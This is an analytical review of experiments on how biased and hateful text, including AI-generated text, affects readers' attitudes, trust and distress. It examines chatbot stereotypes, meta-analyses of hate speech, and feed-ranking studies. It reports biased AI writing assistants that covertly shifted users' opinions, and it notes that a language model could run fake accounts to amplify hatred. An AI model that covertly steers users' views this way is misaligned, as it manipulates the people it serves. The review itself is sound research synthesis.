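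The affected group also changed as the work went on. *Stereo-Typing*, a 2025 conference poster by Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues on the 990-person experiment, reported the effect among women as a whole (p < 0.001). *Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots Reinforce the Credibility of a Sexist Stereotype*, an earlier version of the four-experiment paper with 2,065 participants, reported it in conservative women only. When researchers can divide people by both gender and politics, an effect may appear in some subgroup by chance. The right check is to run further experiments, as this team did. But a low p-value doesn't show whether the shift was large, and the average effect over all readers would be much smaller than the effect in the one group that responded.

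The readers who came to find the stereotype more credible were women, the people it disparages. If this finding holds, it complicates the idea that targeted readers suffer distress while bystanders change their beliefs. Williams-Ceci and colleagues speculate that the stereotype threatens women's sense of their group's standing, and that this threat combines with what a reader is already inclined to believe.

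### Trust in a prejudiced chatbot

Readers may also respond to prejudice by trusting the chatbot less. In *Prejudiced interactions with large language models (LLMs) reduce trustworthiness and behavioral intentions*, Petzel and Sowerby (2025) ran three preregistered experiments in which people viewed ChatGPT conversations that were either unbiased or contained racial or gender disparities in salary. Black Americans and women rated language models as less trustworthy after the prejudiced conversations than after the unbiased ones, and those who trusted the models more were more willing to use them.

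White Americans and men, by contrast, had a stronger intention to use the models when the prejudiced answers matched their own implicit biases (automatic associations that people may not be aware of). Answers that drive away the people they disadvantage may therefore not deter others, and may even attract them.

Losing trust in a biased tool is partly healthy. Someone who has seen a chatbot recommend lower pay for Black workers is right to be careful with its salary advice. Petzel and Sowerby worry more that existing gaps could grow if Black people and women avoid tools that help everyone else at work or in education. But their experiments measured intentions, and people often keep using a product after saying they will use it less.

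The experiments also showed people a salary gap that users normally can't see, because they get only their own answer. In ordinary use, biased salary advice may reduce users' trust in the chatbot only a little and do more damage to the people who follow it.

### Advice that contains a stereotype

People follow stereotyped advice while they can see it. In four experiments, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed 782 people photos of young white men and women and asked them to pick the traits that best fitted their first impressions (*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*). Participants judged 24 faces alone, then 24 new ones with help from what they believed was an AI that could read character from faces. In the first two experiments, each face came with two traits typical of male stereotypes, two typical of female stereotypes and two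 neutral ones. The supposed AI highlighted two of the six.

Even without recommendations, participants picked more "male" traits for men and more "female" traits for women. Stereotyped recommendations strengthened this tendency, and recommendations that went against the stereotypes reversed it. In the second experiment, with 191 people, the difference between these two conditions had a *d* of 2.59, more than three times the conventional threshold for a large effect.

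That number is less alarming than it sounds. It compares two groups that got opposite advice, and participants answered by clicking on the same list in which the advice was highlighted, which doesn't take much conviction. Allan and colleagues also did not retest anyone after the advice was gone, so the experiments show that people use biased suggestions, but not whether their view of men and women changed.

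In the second experiment by Allan and colleagues, people given stereotyped advice showed 46 percent of the bias they would have shown by accepting every recommendation. People given the opposite advice showed 29 percent, in the opposite direction. Allan and colleagues conclude that stereotyped advice spreads more easily than advice against stereotypes, but participants leaned towards the stereotype from the start, which could also explain the difference. If that lean was worth 8.5 percentage points and both kinds of advice shifted people by 37.5 points, the totals would be 46 and 29.

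The better evidence for a difference comes from comparing responses to men's and women's faces. People accepted "male" traits for women about as readily as "female" ones, but were more reluctant to accept "female" traits for men. This resembles the discomfort over men and lipstick, and these participants included both men and women.

In the last two experiments, GPT-3.5 wrote a description of about 30 words for each face, based on traits that Allan and colleagues supplied. These polite descriptions shifted people's choices much as the highlighted words had. Descriptions based on neutral traits removed participants' own bias in one experiment but left it intact in the other, so neutral output doesn't reliably correct readers' bias.

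Any effect that outlasts the advice is probably much smaller. In *Biased AI Outputs Can Impact Humans' Implicit Bias* (Sim, Brigham and colleagues, 2025), 1,881 people across three studies tried a simulated image generator that returned pictures of physicists, nurses and other workers. They then took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words when "men" shares a computer key with words like "genius", and again when "women" does. People who are faster with the first pairing associate brilliance more strongly with men.

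Stereotyped pictures did not strengthen that association compared with pictures of neutral objects such as DVDs. Pictures that reversed the stereotype, showing women as physicists and men as nurses, weakened it. Fewer than 5 percent of participants preferred the reversed pictures, so using them to fix the problem would be unpopular. More frequent users of image generators held more sexist views, but this is only a correlation, and people with such views may use the generators more.

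The results from Sim and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues are consistent. Adults have met the ideas that women cook and that geniuses are men many times, so one more example adds little, while a counterexample is unusual enough to notice. AI might therefore do more damage where people don't have an opinion yet. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research on image search that did find a change in beliefs, using occupations so obscure that few people had preconceptions about them.

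### Writing with a biased assistant

The clearest changes of opinion come from experiments in which people write with an AI. Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, as reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023). Compared with people who wrote alone, those whose AI assistant favoured one side were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with that side, and more likely to say they held that opinion.

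*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, reports two preregistered follow-up experiments with 2,582 people in total. Dolan (2026) describes them in detail in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. While some of them wrote, GPT-3.5 repeatedly suggested phrases of about 24 words favouring the tests, which they could insert by pressing the tab key. Others read a list of the AI's arguments before they started, and a control group had no help.

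People with the biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group, on a five-point scale. If answers had a standard deviation of about one point, that would be a *d* of nearly 0.5, a medium effect. The list of arguments shifted opinions less, so the information in the suggestions can't account for the whole shift. Even the 30 percent or so who accepted no suggestions moved towards the AI's view, though people who reject every suggestion may differ from the control group in other ways.

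For the second experiment, the team recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with GPT-4 suggesting liberal or conservative arguments depending on the topic. Participants moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, and the control group did not. Telling people about the bias, whether before they wrote or straight afterwards, made no difference. Most thought the suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

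It is still unclear why writing has this effect. People may adjust their opinion to match what they have just written because the mismatch is uncomfortable. They may infer their own opinion from their text, as they might infer someone else's. Or the AI's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they answer the survey. If the last explanation is correct, the effect could fade within hours, and the experiments measured only the short term. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the possibility that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population, but the shift would have to last.

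These topics have little to do with prejudice, but one experiment tested gender stereotypes in hiring. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people use an autocomplete tool to evaluate two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. Suggestions about John were always neutral. Depending on the group, suggestions about Jennifer used stereotypically female traits (supportive, empathetic), stereotypically male traits (analytical, ambitious) or neutral ones. When the suggestions used male traits, people judged Jennifer more competent, chose her as leader and offered her a higher salary. They were also less willing to work with her, which Liu and colleagues interpreted as a possible backlash against a woman who doesn't fit expectations.

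This experiment comes closest to measuring how people act, although the applicants were fictional. A few suggested adjectives were enough to change a salary offer. The published result is about suggestions that helped Jennifer. It would be unwise to assume that stereotyped suggestions would hurt her by the same amount, because stereotyped pictures added little in the other experiments.

### Does AI text weigh more than a stranger's comment?

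None of these experiments seems to have tested the same biased text under both an AI label and a human label. The evidence on whether AI text influences people more than human text does is therefore indirect, and it is also mixed.

One reason to expect AI to influence people more than another person would is that it looks neutral. A stranger who writes that women can't do maths is obviously prejudiced, while a chatbot that writes the same thing doesn't seem to be. Allan and colleagues told participants nothing about how accurate their supposed AI was, and people followed it anyway. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI that was in fact biased. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer about a third of the time. People also defer to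 other people, so this shows only that they sometimes defer to biased AI, not that they defer to it more than they would to a person.

Conversation may add to the effect. *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 180 people would form false memories after an AI slipped them misinformation. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, a misleading chatbot had the strongest effect, while a misleading written summary increased false memories only slightly, which could have been due to chance. Unlike a comment under a news story, a chatbot can repeat a claim, respond to doubts and flatter the user. Together with the typing animation and autocomplete results, this suggests that the same sentence can affect people differently depending on the interface.

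There are also reasons to expect less influence. In an online experiment with 3,552 people, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that players in economic games were less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT made the decisions for their partner. People seem to feel less bound by social rules when a machine is involved, and they may care less about how it evaluates them. A chatbot's insult is also a much weaker sign than a person's that somebody despises you and might act on it, although readers could still take it as evidence of what the company tolerates.

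AI's persuasive effects may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026, *Taming toxic talk*) worked with seven large Reddit communities and invited people who had recently posted toxic comments to talk with a chatbot designed to change their behaviour. The experiment had 893 participants, and their toxic behaviour over the next month did not differ significantly from that of a control group. Changing an established habit is harder than nudging an opinion on fracking, and the chatbots were encouraging kindness. Still, this is one of the few tests of AI persuasion that tracked people's behaviour for weeks afterwards.

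The reasons to expect AI text to have extra influence apply mainly when it is polite. A chatbot that uses a slur looks broken or tampered with rather than neutral. Even without abusive language, the salary disparities in Petzel and Sowerby's experiments reduced trust. A subtle stereotype is probably more persuasive from an AI than from a stranger, and open hatred less persuasive. This is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested the claim about open hatred.

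### The missing experiment on hateful text

No published experiment seems to have exposed readers to overtly hateful AI-generated text and measured the effect on them. None seems to have given people the same hateful text and varied whether they think an AI wrote it, either. The literature is scattered, so a study may have been missed, but the experiments that are easy to find all use text much milder than slurs.

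Ethics partly explains why these experiments avoid more harmful text. Wang and colleagues chose errors that participants probably encounter already, to avoid causing unusual discomfort, and Allan and colleagues deliberately kept their stereotypes non-toxic. Researchers who study other kinds of influence try to keep toxicity out of their experiments. Before the political experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the team simulated both civil and abusive participants, generated the chatbot's replies and scored them with Perspective. Every reply fell in the non-toxic range. This was a responsible precaution, but it means the experiment provides no evidence about toxic replies.

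Researchers do show participants hateful comments by people, with warnings and a debriefing, so an AI version is not unthinkable. It would need four groups: hateful or neutral text, each with a label naming either a person or an AI as the author. It would also have to be large. Suppose hateful text labelled as human raises distress by a *d* of 0.30 and the AI label halves that. The experiment then has to detect a difference of 0.15 between two effects, and for an 80 percent chance of doing so at the usual level of significance, each group needs about

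$$n = 4\left(\frac{2.8}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ people.}$$

That is about 5,600 participants, more than in any experiment described here. Detecting the 0.30 effect alone would take only about 175 people per group. Comparing targeted readers with bystanders would require an even larger sample, and recruiting enough targeted readers may be the hardest part.

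## Whether hateful text changes what readers think of the group attacked

Without experiments on openly hateful AI text, the evidence comes from hateful text that people wrote, such as online comments and political advertisements. Most of this evidence concerns bystanders. Experiments on human-written text suggest that a few hateful comments change the average bystander's opinion of the group slightly or not at all, and that people who already dislike the group may react most.

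### Three ways hateful text could change opinions

The simplest possibility is that readers take the text as information. Someone reads a false claim that refugees commit most of the burglaries in their town, has no figures to check it against, and thinks of burglary the next time refugees come up. If so, a polite false statistic should do more damage than a slur, which makes no factual claim. The effect should be largest for groups the reader knows little about. A single reading could be enough, and a credible correction should undo at least some of the damage.

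Desensitisation works through feelings and takes repetition. Most readers are shocked by the first slurs they see and sympathise with the people attacked. After seeing many more, they hardly react, and hateful remarks start to seem ordinary. They also sympathise less with the group, which makes them want to keep their distance from it. If this explanation is right, readers should find hateful text less offensive before they become more prejudiced, and they should also react less to insults they haven't seen before. The process may be reversible. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* cites recent findings that exercises meant to build empathy made people sensitive to hate speech again.

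Readers may also infer from hateful text what other people think. A comment section full of abuse, with many likes and no objections, suggests that many people agree with it. Some readers may then adopt the view to fit in, while others who already held it may feel free to say so. If this happens, readers' estimates of other people's opinions should change first. More hateful comments should have a larger effect, and objections from other users should reduce it. What readers say in public could change even if their private opinions don't.

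These mechanisms can operate together, but they don't apply equally well to AI-generated text. A false claim from a chatbot can mislead someone just as a person's can. Desensitisation needs frequent exposure, which few people seem to get from ordinary chats unless they ask for hateful text. A reader who knows that a machine wrote an insult learns little about what other people think of the group, although a bot posing as a person could give a false impression of public opinion.

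### The pooled experiments

The most thorough attempt to combine the evidence is a meta-analysis by Madriaza and colleagues, published in the Campbell series of social research reviews. They searched 20 databases and 51 websites for studies published up to December 2021, screened more than 15,000 publications and kept 55 studies: 22 randomised experiments, 8 quasi-experiments (which compare groups without assigning people at random) and 25 correlational studies. All but two of the 55 used Western participants. The hateful material included newspaper articles, broadcasts and election advertising as well as social media posts.

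Madriaza and colleagues sorted 101 effects into 43 outcomes, from stereotypes to life satisfaction, and found enough studies for 24 meta-analyses. Most of these combine only two or three studies. The table gives the experimental results on attitudes. A positive *d* means exposure increased the outcome, and the last column shows where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall.

| Outcome | Experiments | People | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) | Range for a new study |
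|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative attitudes to the group | 8 | 1,803 | 0.414 (0.005 to 0.824) | −1.054 to 1.882 |
| Negative stereotypes | 9 | 1,932 | 0.28 (−0.018 to 0.586) | −0.796 to 1.364 |
| Positive attitudes to the group | 3 | 294 | −0.227 (−0.466 to 0.011) | −1.904 to 1.45 |
| Support for the hateful content | 2 | 386 | 1.932 (−0.831 to 4.695) | not calculated |
| Support for political violence | 2 | 373 | 0.081 (−0.122 to 0.284) | not calculated |

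Taken at face value, the first row shows a fairly substantial effect. A *d* of 0.414 means that about 62 percent of the time, a randomly chosen person who had seen hateful content would have a more negative attitude than one who hadn't. But the interval only just excludes zero. The intervals for stereotypes and positive attitudes include zero, though both average effects are in the same direction.

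Madriaza and colleagues also write that exposure does not increase support for hate content or political violence, but they misread their own figures on hate content. The average effect in the two experiments is an enormous increase, but the interval is wide enough to include a large decrease, so they provide almost no evidence either way. The result on political violence is more informative, because it makes a medium-sized increase unlikely. However, one of the two experiments behind it tested young Muslims who had seen anti-Muslim messages, so it provides little evidence about bystanders.

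Exposure also reduced trust between groups (*d* = −0.308, interval −0.559 to −0.058). This estimate comes from two experiments in the same doctoral thesis, one with Muslim participants and the other with non-Muslims.

The correlational studies found a similar link between exposure and negative attitudes, with an average *d* of 0.322. That average is hard to interpret because it combines just two very different sources, a survey of Polish teenagers and a study of Nazi indoctrination in Germany.

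### How firm the average is

The eight experiments on negative attitudes disagree with one another far more than chance would explain. Madriaza and colleagues estimate that 94 percent of the variation in their results comes from real differences between the studies, such as the material, the readers or the group attacked. The range for a new study takes this into account:

$$0.414 \pm 2.45\sqrt{0.316+0.044}\approx -1.05 \text{ to } 1.88$$

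Here 0.316 is the variance of the true effects across studies, 0.044 is the squared standard error of the average, and 2.45 is the multiplier for eight studies. If the true effects follow a bell curve, nearly a quarter of them are below zero, and hateful content made people's attitudes less negative in those settings. That could happen if readers were repelled by the hatred and sided with its victims.

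The confidence interval in the table is also a little too narrow, because it doesn't account for how imprecisely eight studies can estimate the variation between them. Using the multiplier for a sample of eight (2.36 instead of 1.96) widens the interval to about −0.08 to 0.91, which includes zero.

When Madriaza and colleagues left out a study by Steele, Parker and Lickel, the average fell by more than half, from 0.414 to 0.189, with an interval from −0.143 to 0.520. They nevertheless concluded that leaving it out made no important difference. The eight studies had similar weights, so the omitted one must have had a *d* of roughly 2, which is extraordinary for a study of attitudes. It had 96 participants, and its title describes "the effects of an external call for terrorism on anti-Muslim attitudes". A call for terrorism can make people afraid of a group in a way that an insult to that group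 can't, so the result probably doesn't apply to ordinary hate speech.

Publication bias is another concern. If journals publish everything, small studies should scatter evenly around the average, but those with low results seem to be missing here. Madriaza and colleagues used a method called trim and fill, which adds hypothetical missing studies until the scatter is symmetrical. It added four to each of the two largest meta-analyses. The average for negative attitudes dropped to −0.114 and the average for stereotypes to −0.016. Both intervals extend well to either side of zero.

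These corrected figures show how easily the effect disappears, but they aren't better estimates than the uncorrected ones. Trim and fill is unreliable with so few studies, as Madriaza and colleagues acknowledge, and a single extreme result can create the lopsided pattern that the method treats as a sign of missing studies.

The quality of the experiments is hard to judge. Only 8 of the 22 randomised experiments in the review described a sound method of randomisation, and 13 didn't give enough information to tell whether the groups were similar at the start. The randomisation may still have been sound, since survey software usually assigns people to groups automatically. But small groups can differ by chance, and readers of these papers often can't check whether they did.

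Some of the numbers in the review are also suspicious. In one study from Kuwait, exposure supposedly reduced support for freedom of expression by a *d* of 5.5, which would mean that the two groups' answers hardly overlapped. An error in the original data or in the conversion to *d* seems more likely than such a large effect from a few newspaper comments.

Even if the average were sound, it would be hard to apply to online text, because only one of the eight experiments on negative attitudes used social media. Four used political propaganda and three used traditional media. The social media experiment had a slightly negative *d* of −0.172, with an interval from −1.532 to 1.188.

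Madriaza and colleagues nevertheless "confidently conclude" that exposure to hate harms individuals, communities and society, although they advise caution elsewhere in the paper. That confidence isn't justified for bystanders' attitudes. Their figures make it plausible that some hateful material makes some readers more negative towards the group attacked, but they don't establish that a typical hateful comment does so, and 0.4 is probably too high for its average effect.

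### Evidence for desensitisation

The main test of desensitisation is *Exposure to hate speech increases prejudice through desensitization* (Soral, Bilewicz and Winiewski, 2018), which reports two nationally representative surveys and an experiment in Poland. In the first survey, 1,007 adults said how often they came across hate speech against Muslims or gay people, rated how offensive they found six hateful statements, and said whether they would accept members of these groups as co-workers, neighbours or relatives. People who saw hate speech more often found it less offensive, and those who found it less offensive were less willing to accept members of the groups.

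The other survey asked 682 people aged 16 to 18 about refugees. According to *How Verbal Aggression Transforms Into Prejudice*, a summary from a society of aggression researchers, the pattern was particularly strong in this group. Soral and colleagues also tested whether the link with prejudice arose because seeing hate speech weakens people's sense of social norms. Weakened norms didn't explain the link, but reduced sensitivity to hate speech did. This is some evidence for desensitisation over norms, but a weak sense of norms is different from a belief that most people hate refugees, so the third mechanism could still contribute.

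Neither survey can establish causation. As Pacific Standard's *How Hate Speech Boosts Bigotry and Intolerance* points out, prejudiced people may see more hate speech because of the people they associate with online. They would also find it less offensive, so prejudice could produce the whole pattern without any desensitisation.

To test whether reading hate speech changes people's attitudes, Soral and colleagues gave 76 people, mostly students, five pages from online discussion forums and asked them to judge the design and readability. For half of the participants, one of the five comments on each page was hate speech. Everyone then rated how offensive they found 15 disparaging statements about various groups and answered questions about accepting members of minorities. Those who had seen the hateful comments found the statements less offensive and gave answers that showed more prejudice.

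Participants in the experiment thought they were judging web pages, so they had less reason to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But the experiment was small and could reliably detect only fairly large effects. Madriaza and colleagues put the size of the difference in willingness to accept minorities at a *d* of 0.469, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.928. They also got the direction wrong, listing the result as a fall in the intention to discriminate, while Soral and colleagues report a rise in prejudice. Madriaza and colleagues may have read a scale of acceptance as a scale of rejection.

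Reading five hateful comments in one sitting is also a poor approximation of years of exposure. Participants may have rated the later statements as less offensive because they had just read something worse. That would change how they used the rating scale without making them more tolerant of hatred.

A result from a much larger study fits this alternative. For *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation*, Munzert, Traunmüller and colleagues (2025) asked 2,622 Germans and Americans to judge eight invented social media posts each, ranging from mildly controversial remarks to calls for killing people. Participants rated the later posts as less hateful than the first one, but they became more willing to delete them. If the lower ratings meant that participants had become desensitised to hate speech, they should have become less willing to delete it.

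Madriaza and colleagues also argue for desensitisation on the grounds that readers seem no more shocked or disgusted by hateful content than by other content. The experimental evidence for this comes from two studies, with an average *d* of 0.031 and an interval from −1.219 to 1.280. The interval is so wide that the results are also consistent with hateful content causing much more shock or disgust.

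In a panel study from Austria, published in 2025 in the *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*, Rinat Meerson, Kevin Koban and Jörg Matthes surveyed a sample of the general population aged 16 and over in the summer of 2023 and again about two months later. According to a summary by Barr for the University of Vienna, they asked separately about incivility (such as vulgar language), intolerance (discriminatory or exclusionary statements) and threats. Only intolerance corresponds closely to hate speech.

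People who encountered more hate of any of these kinds were more likely to confront it directly, for example by replying to the person who posted it. Those who saw more incivility were less supportive of moderating it, but people wanted action against intolerance and threats however often they saw them. Frequent exposure also didn't change how common people thought online hate was.

These findings make it less likely that people become generally numb to hatred. They don't rule it out, because the study relied on self-reports, and people who often argue with hateful users will naturally see more hate. The study also measured what people wanted done about hate, whereas Soral and colleagues measured prejudice, and someone can report every racist post they see and still become a little less comfortable with the people those posts attack.

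### What readers think other people believe

Schäfer, Sülflow and Reiners ran the best test of whether readers infer that others approve of prejudice, a preregistered experiment with 920 Facebook users in German-speaking countries (*Hate Speech as an Indicator for the State of the Society*). They showed participants a news post about Muslims or gay people, followed by eight comments, of which none, two or six were hateful. One hateful comment described Islam as "an inhuman cult" with fanatical followers. Participants then estimated what share of Facebook users, and of society as a whole, had a negative attitude to the group.

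The hateful comments didn't clearly raise these estimates. Participants who saw no hate speech guessed that 44.6 percent of Facebook users disliked Muslims, compared with 45.5 percent among those who saw some. Given the sample sizes, the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about five percentage points. The estimate for gay people fell slightly, from 39.2 to 37.4 percent. Seeing six hateful comments had no clear effect beyond that of seeing two.

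Participants may have had little room to become more pessimistic. Schäfer and colleagues cite German surveys in which about 25 percent of people had negative attitudes toward Muslims and 12 percent toward gay people. Even participants who saw only neutral comments estimated these shares at 42 and 39 percent. Most German internet users have already seen hateful comments, so eight more give them little new information. The mechanism could still matter on a new platform, or for a group that people rarely see attacked.

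Schäfer and colleagues also planned to test whether the comments changed attitudes to the groups. The questions they meant to combine into one score didn't measure the same thing closely enough, so the researchers dropped this test and looked at six statements separately, such as "Muslims should not be allowed to wear headscarves in public institutions". For three of the six, the effect of hateful comments depended on what people already thought of the group. People with negative views, and in some cases neutral ones, agreed more with the restrictions after seeing hateful comments, but those with positive views did not.

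It makes sense that hateful comments would mainly affect people who are already inclined to agree. That would explain why average effects are small and why studies with different participants disagree. But this was an exploratory analysis of six questions, and some comparison groups were small because few participants disliked gay people. The result needs to be repeated in a preregistered study with more prejudiced readers. If the pattern is real, a mostly well-educated sample like this one will underestimate the effect on the wider public.

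The experiment by Munzert and colleagues produced a change in the opposite direction. They asked half of their participants about free speech and some extreme opinions before they judged the eight posts, and the other half afterwards. Germans who had seen the posts were about 5 percentage points less likely to agree with an anti-Muslim statement. Across both countries, those who had seen the posts were also about 8 points less likely to say that others should be free to express deeply offensive opinions. All the effects were smaller than *d* = 0.25.

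The task probably explains much of this. Participants acted as moderators and had to decide whether each post was hateful and how to punish its author, which reminded them that such statements are unacceptable. Some may have hidden their real opinion of Muslims for the same reason. The students in Poland were thinking about page design, and their attitudes shifted in the opposite direction. Hateful text may influence readers who skim it more than those who stop to judge it, though no experiment seems to have compared the two directly.

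### Hostile posts in real feeds

Field experiments can avoid the invented pages and captive audiences of laboratory experiments by changing what people see in their own social media feeds. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the clearest example. It reports a preregistered experiment with 1,256 users of X over ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. While participants browsed, a language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and software moved these posts up the feed for some people and down for others.

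According to Northeastern Global News, the team didn't remove any posts, and participants couldn't notice the change. Those who saw more hostile posts became about 2 points colder towards the other party on a 0-to-100 scale, and those who saw fewer became about 2 points warmer. Assuming such ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, each change is a *d* of about 0.1.

This is stronger evidence than most of the experiments in the Campbell review provide, because the posts were real, the participants were using X as they normally would, and they had little chance to guess what the researchers expected. The effect is small, but it came from reordering posts for less than two weeks, and a platform makes that kind of change for millions of people at once.

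However, hostility between parties isn't hate speech in the sense used here, because party affiliation isn't a protected characteristic. Many Americans openly say they dislike the other party, but far fewer would say so about an ethnic group, so posts attacking minorities might persuade fewer readers or provoke more backlash. The posts in the experiment also included antidemocratic statements, which may have contributed to the effect. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment that varies how much racist or anti-Muslim text people see.

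Longer exposure doesn't necessarily produce larger effects. In another field experiment during the same campaign, researchers changed the ranking of posts on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months. Their index of hostility between the parties fell by an average of only 0.03 standard deviations, and they found no effect on empathy for the other side or on support for partisan violence. The two experiments used different algorithms, so the difference in their results doesn't show that the effect fades. But it is a reason not to assume that a ten-day effect would grow in proportion over a year.

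There is very little evidence on how long any of these changes last. Piccardi and colleagues showed that a ten-day change in the feed can alter people's feelings, but they did not show that the effect persists for months after the feed goes back to normal. In most of the laboratory experiments, people answered questions minutes after reading the text. Madriaza and colleagues found only two studies that followed participants over time, and they used only the first measurement after exposure from each to make them comparable with the rest, so their averages describe immediate reactions.

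The main sign that hateful messages can have lasting effects is a German study by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, which is included in the correlational average. It linked Nazi indoctrination to antisemitic beliefs in surveys from 1996 to 2006, half a century after the regime fell. But the Nazi state indoctrinated children at school and punished people who disagreed, so the study is a poor guide to the effect of reading a hateful comment, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

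## Distress among the people attacked and among those paid to read it

Hateful text can hurt the people it attacks without changing anyone's opinion of them. Experiments and diary studies suggest that it upsets targeted readers at the time and may lower their mood the next day, but the evidence doesn't show that it causes depression. Content moderators, who read abuse for a living, often report serious symptoms. They also see violent images and videos, so it's hard to say how much of the damage comes from text.

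### Attacks on a person and attacks on a group

Researchers distinguish individual discrimination, in which the abuser addresses the reader, from vicarious discrimination, in which the reader sees abuse of other people in their group or of the group as a whole. A Black teenager experiences the first when someone sends her a threat because of her race, and the second when she finds a racist joke in a comment section. Hate speech from a chatbot is probably vicarious in most cases, because the model rarely has information about the user's race or religion and is more likely to demean a group than the user.

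For *Identifying online racism*, Gibson, Knox and colleagues (2026) surveyed 135 Black Americans aged 11 to 19 in autumn 2020 and again a year later. They asked about personal attacks (such as threats of violence), attacks on Black people in general (such as racist jokes), and videos of racial violence. Personal attacks were rare, but the average participant saw attacks on Black people in general at least a few times a year.

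After adjusting for earlier symptoms, Gibson and colleagues found that adolescents whose exposure to personal attacks had increased most over the year, or decreased least, had more depressive symptoms at the end of it. They found the same for attacks on the group. Both correlations were 0.19, so changes in exposure accounted for about 4 percent of the differences in symptoms. Changes in exposure to violent videos had no clear link with depression.

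A threat probably hurts more than a joke about the group, and the study by Gibson and colleagues is too small to rule out a difference. With 135 people, a correlation of 0.19 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.35. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which only personal attacks were significantly linked to depression.

Many other studies measure only how much hate people see, which mixes the two kinds of attack. Madriaza and colleagues pooled three samples totaling 8,515 people and found that those who saw more online hate were also much more likely to be its direct targets (*d* = 0.721). Researchers who ignore this overlap will attribute some of the harm done by personal attacks to general exposure.

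### The large effect on depression

The Campbell review's largest estimate of a psychological effect is that hateful content increases depression by a *d* of 1.105. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had seen hateful content would be more depressed than one who hadn't about 78 percent of the time. The only other psychological estimate that comes close is for anxiety about dealing with members of the group attacked (*d* = 0.92), and its interval includes zero. The estimates most directly about readers' own distress and well-being are far smaller.

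| Outcome | Type of study | Studies | People | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Experiments | 2 | 187 | 1.105 (0.797 to 1.423) |
| Depression | Correlational | 5 | 1,933 | 0.271 (0.011 to 0.53) |
| Anxiety about the content | Correlational | 3 | 1,067 | 0.195 (−0.059 to 0.45) |
| Life satisfaction | Correlational | 3 | 1,809 | −0.186 (−0.279 to −0.093) |
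| Negative emotions about the content | Experiments | 2 | 239 | 0.031 (−1.219 to 1.280) |

The 1.105 comes from two studies. The larger, published in 2020, was an online experiment with 210 Black Americans whose average age was 32. They read anti-Black tweets from several accounts, the same tweets from one account, or tweets without hate, and then reported their emotional distress. The other was a 1996 doctoral thesis on how 69 American men, some gay and some straight, reacted to anti-gay commentary in traditional media. It was a quasi-experiment, so its groups may have differed before anyone saw the commentary.

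Madriaza and colleagues classify the outcome of both studies as depression and write of "the development of depressive symptoms". This is misleading for at least the tweet experiment, because feeling awful just after reading racist tweets is a normal reaction, while depression lasts. The questionnaire that Gibson and colleagues used, for example, covers the past two weeks, and an online survey is too short for two weeks of symptoms to develop.

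The calculation also covers only 187 of the 279 people in the two studies, possibly because Madriaza and colleagues left out one of the three tweet groups. If that group was the people who read hateful tweets from a single account, the estimate reflects the more upsetting version of the experiment.

An effect of about 1 is believable for immediate distress among targeted readers, though participants who guessed the study's purpose may have exaggerated a little. This effect is not evidence that reading hateful text makes people clinically depressed.

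In the tweet experiment, people were more distressed when the tweets came from several accounts than when identical tweets came from one, presumably because it seemed that more people shared the hatred. A chatbot that insults a group in a private conversation is only one source, and not a human one, but someone who uses a language model to run twenty fake accounts can make it look as if many people share their hatred.

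### Small correlations and a null result

The correlational estimate for life satisfaction is probably more reliable than the one for depression, but it is small. A *d* of −0.186 is roughly a correlation of −0.09, so exposure to hate accounts for less than 1 percent of the differences in people's life satisfaction. The three samples were adolescents and young people in the United States and Finland, and most of them were not selected for belonging to an attacked group.

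The link with depression might be stronger among targeted readers. In the five correlational studies of depression, the average *d* was 0.327 in samples from minorities and 0.184 in the others. The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few studies it could easily be due to chance.

The review also includes a study of 5.9 million comments from online college communities in the United States. Users who had encountered hateful comments expressed more stress in their own posts (*d* = 0.4). The interval around this estimate is narrow because the dataset is large, but the study did not randomly assign users to see hateful comments, and people who are already stressed may read different discussions.

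The null result for negative emotions is an average of two studies with opposite effects, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the tweet experiment. One study tested Polish students, who were bystanders, and the other tested Muslims in Germany. The sample sizes and the disagreement that Madriaza and colleagues report imply that one effect was roughly 0.6 above zero and the other roughly 0.6 below. The Polish students found hateful statements less offensive after reading hate speech, so the Muslims were presumably the ones who reacted more negatively.

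### Hate against sexual and gender minorities

A 2026 systematic review of online hate against sexual and gender minorities found only 13 quantitative studies, all published since 2019. Studies that surveyed only people from these minorities often found that more than 85 percent had encountered such hate. People who encountered more of it tended to have more depression, anxiety and substance use, and to hide their identity more.

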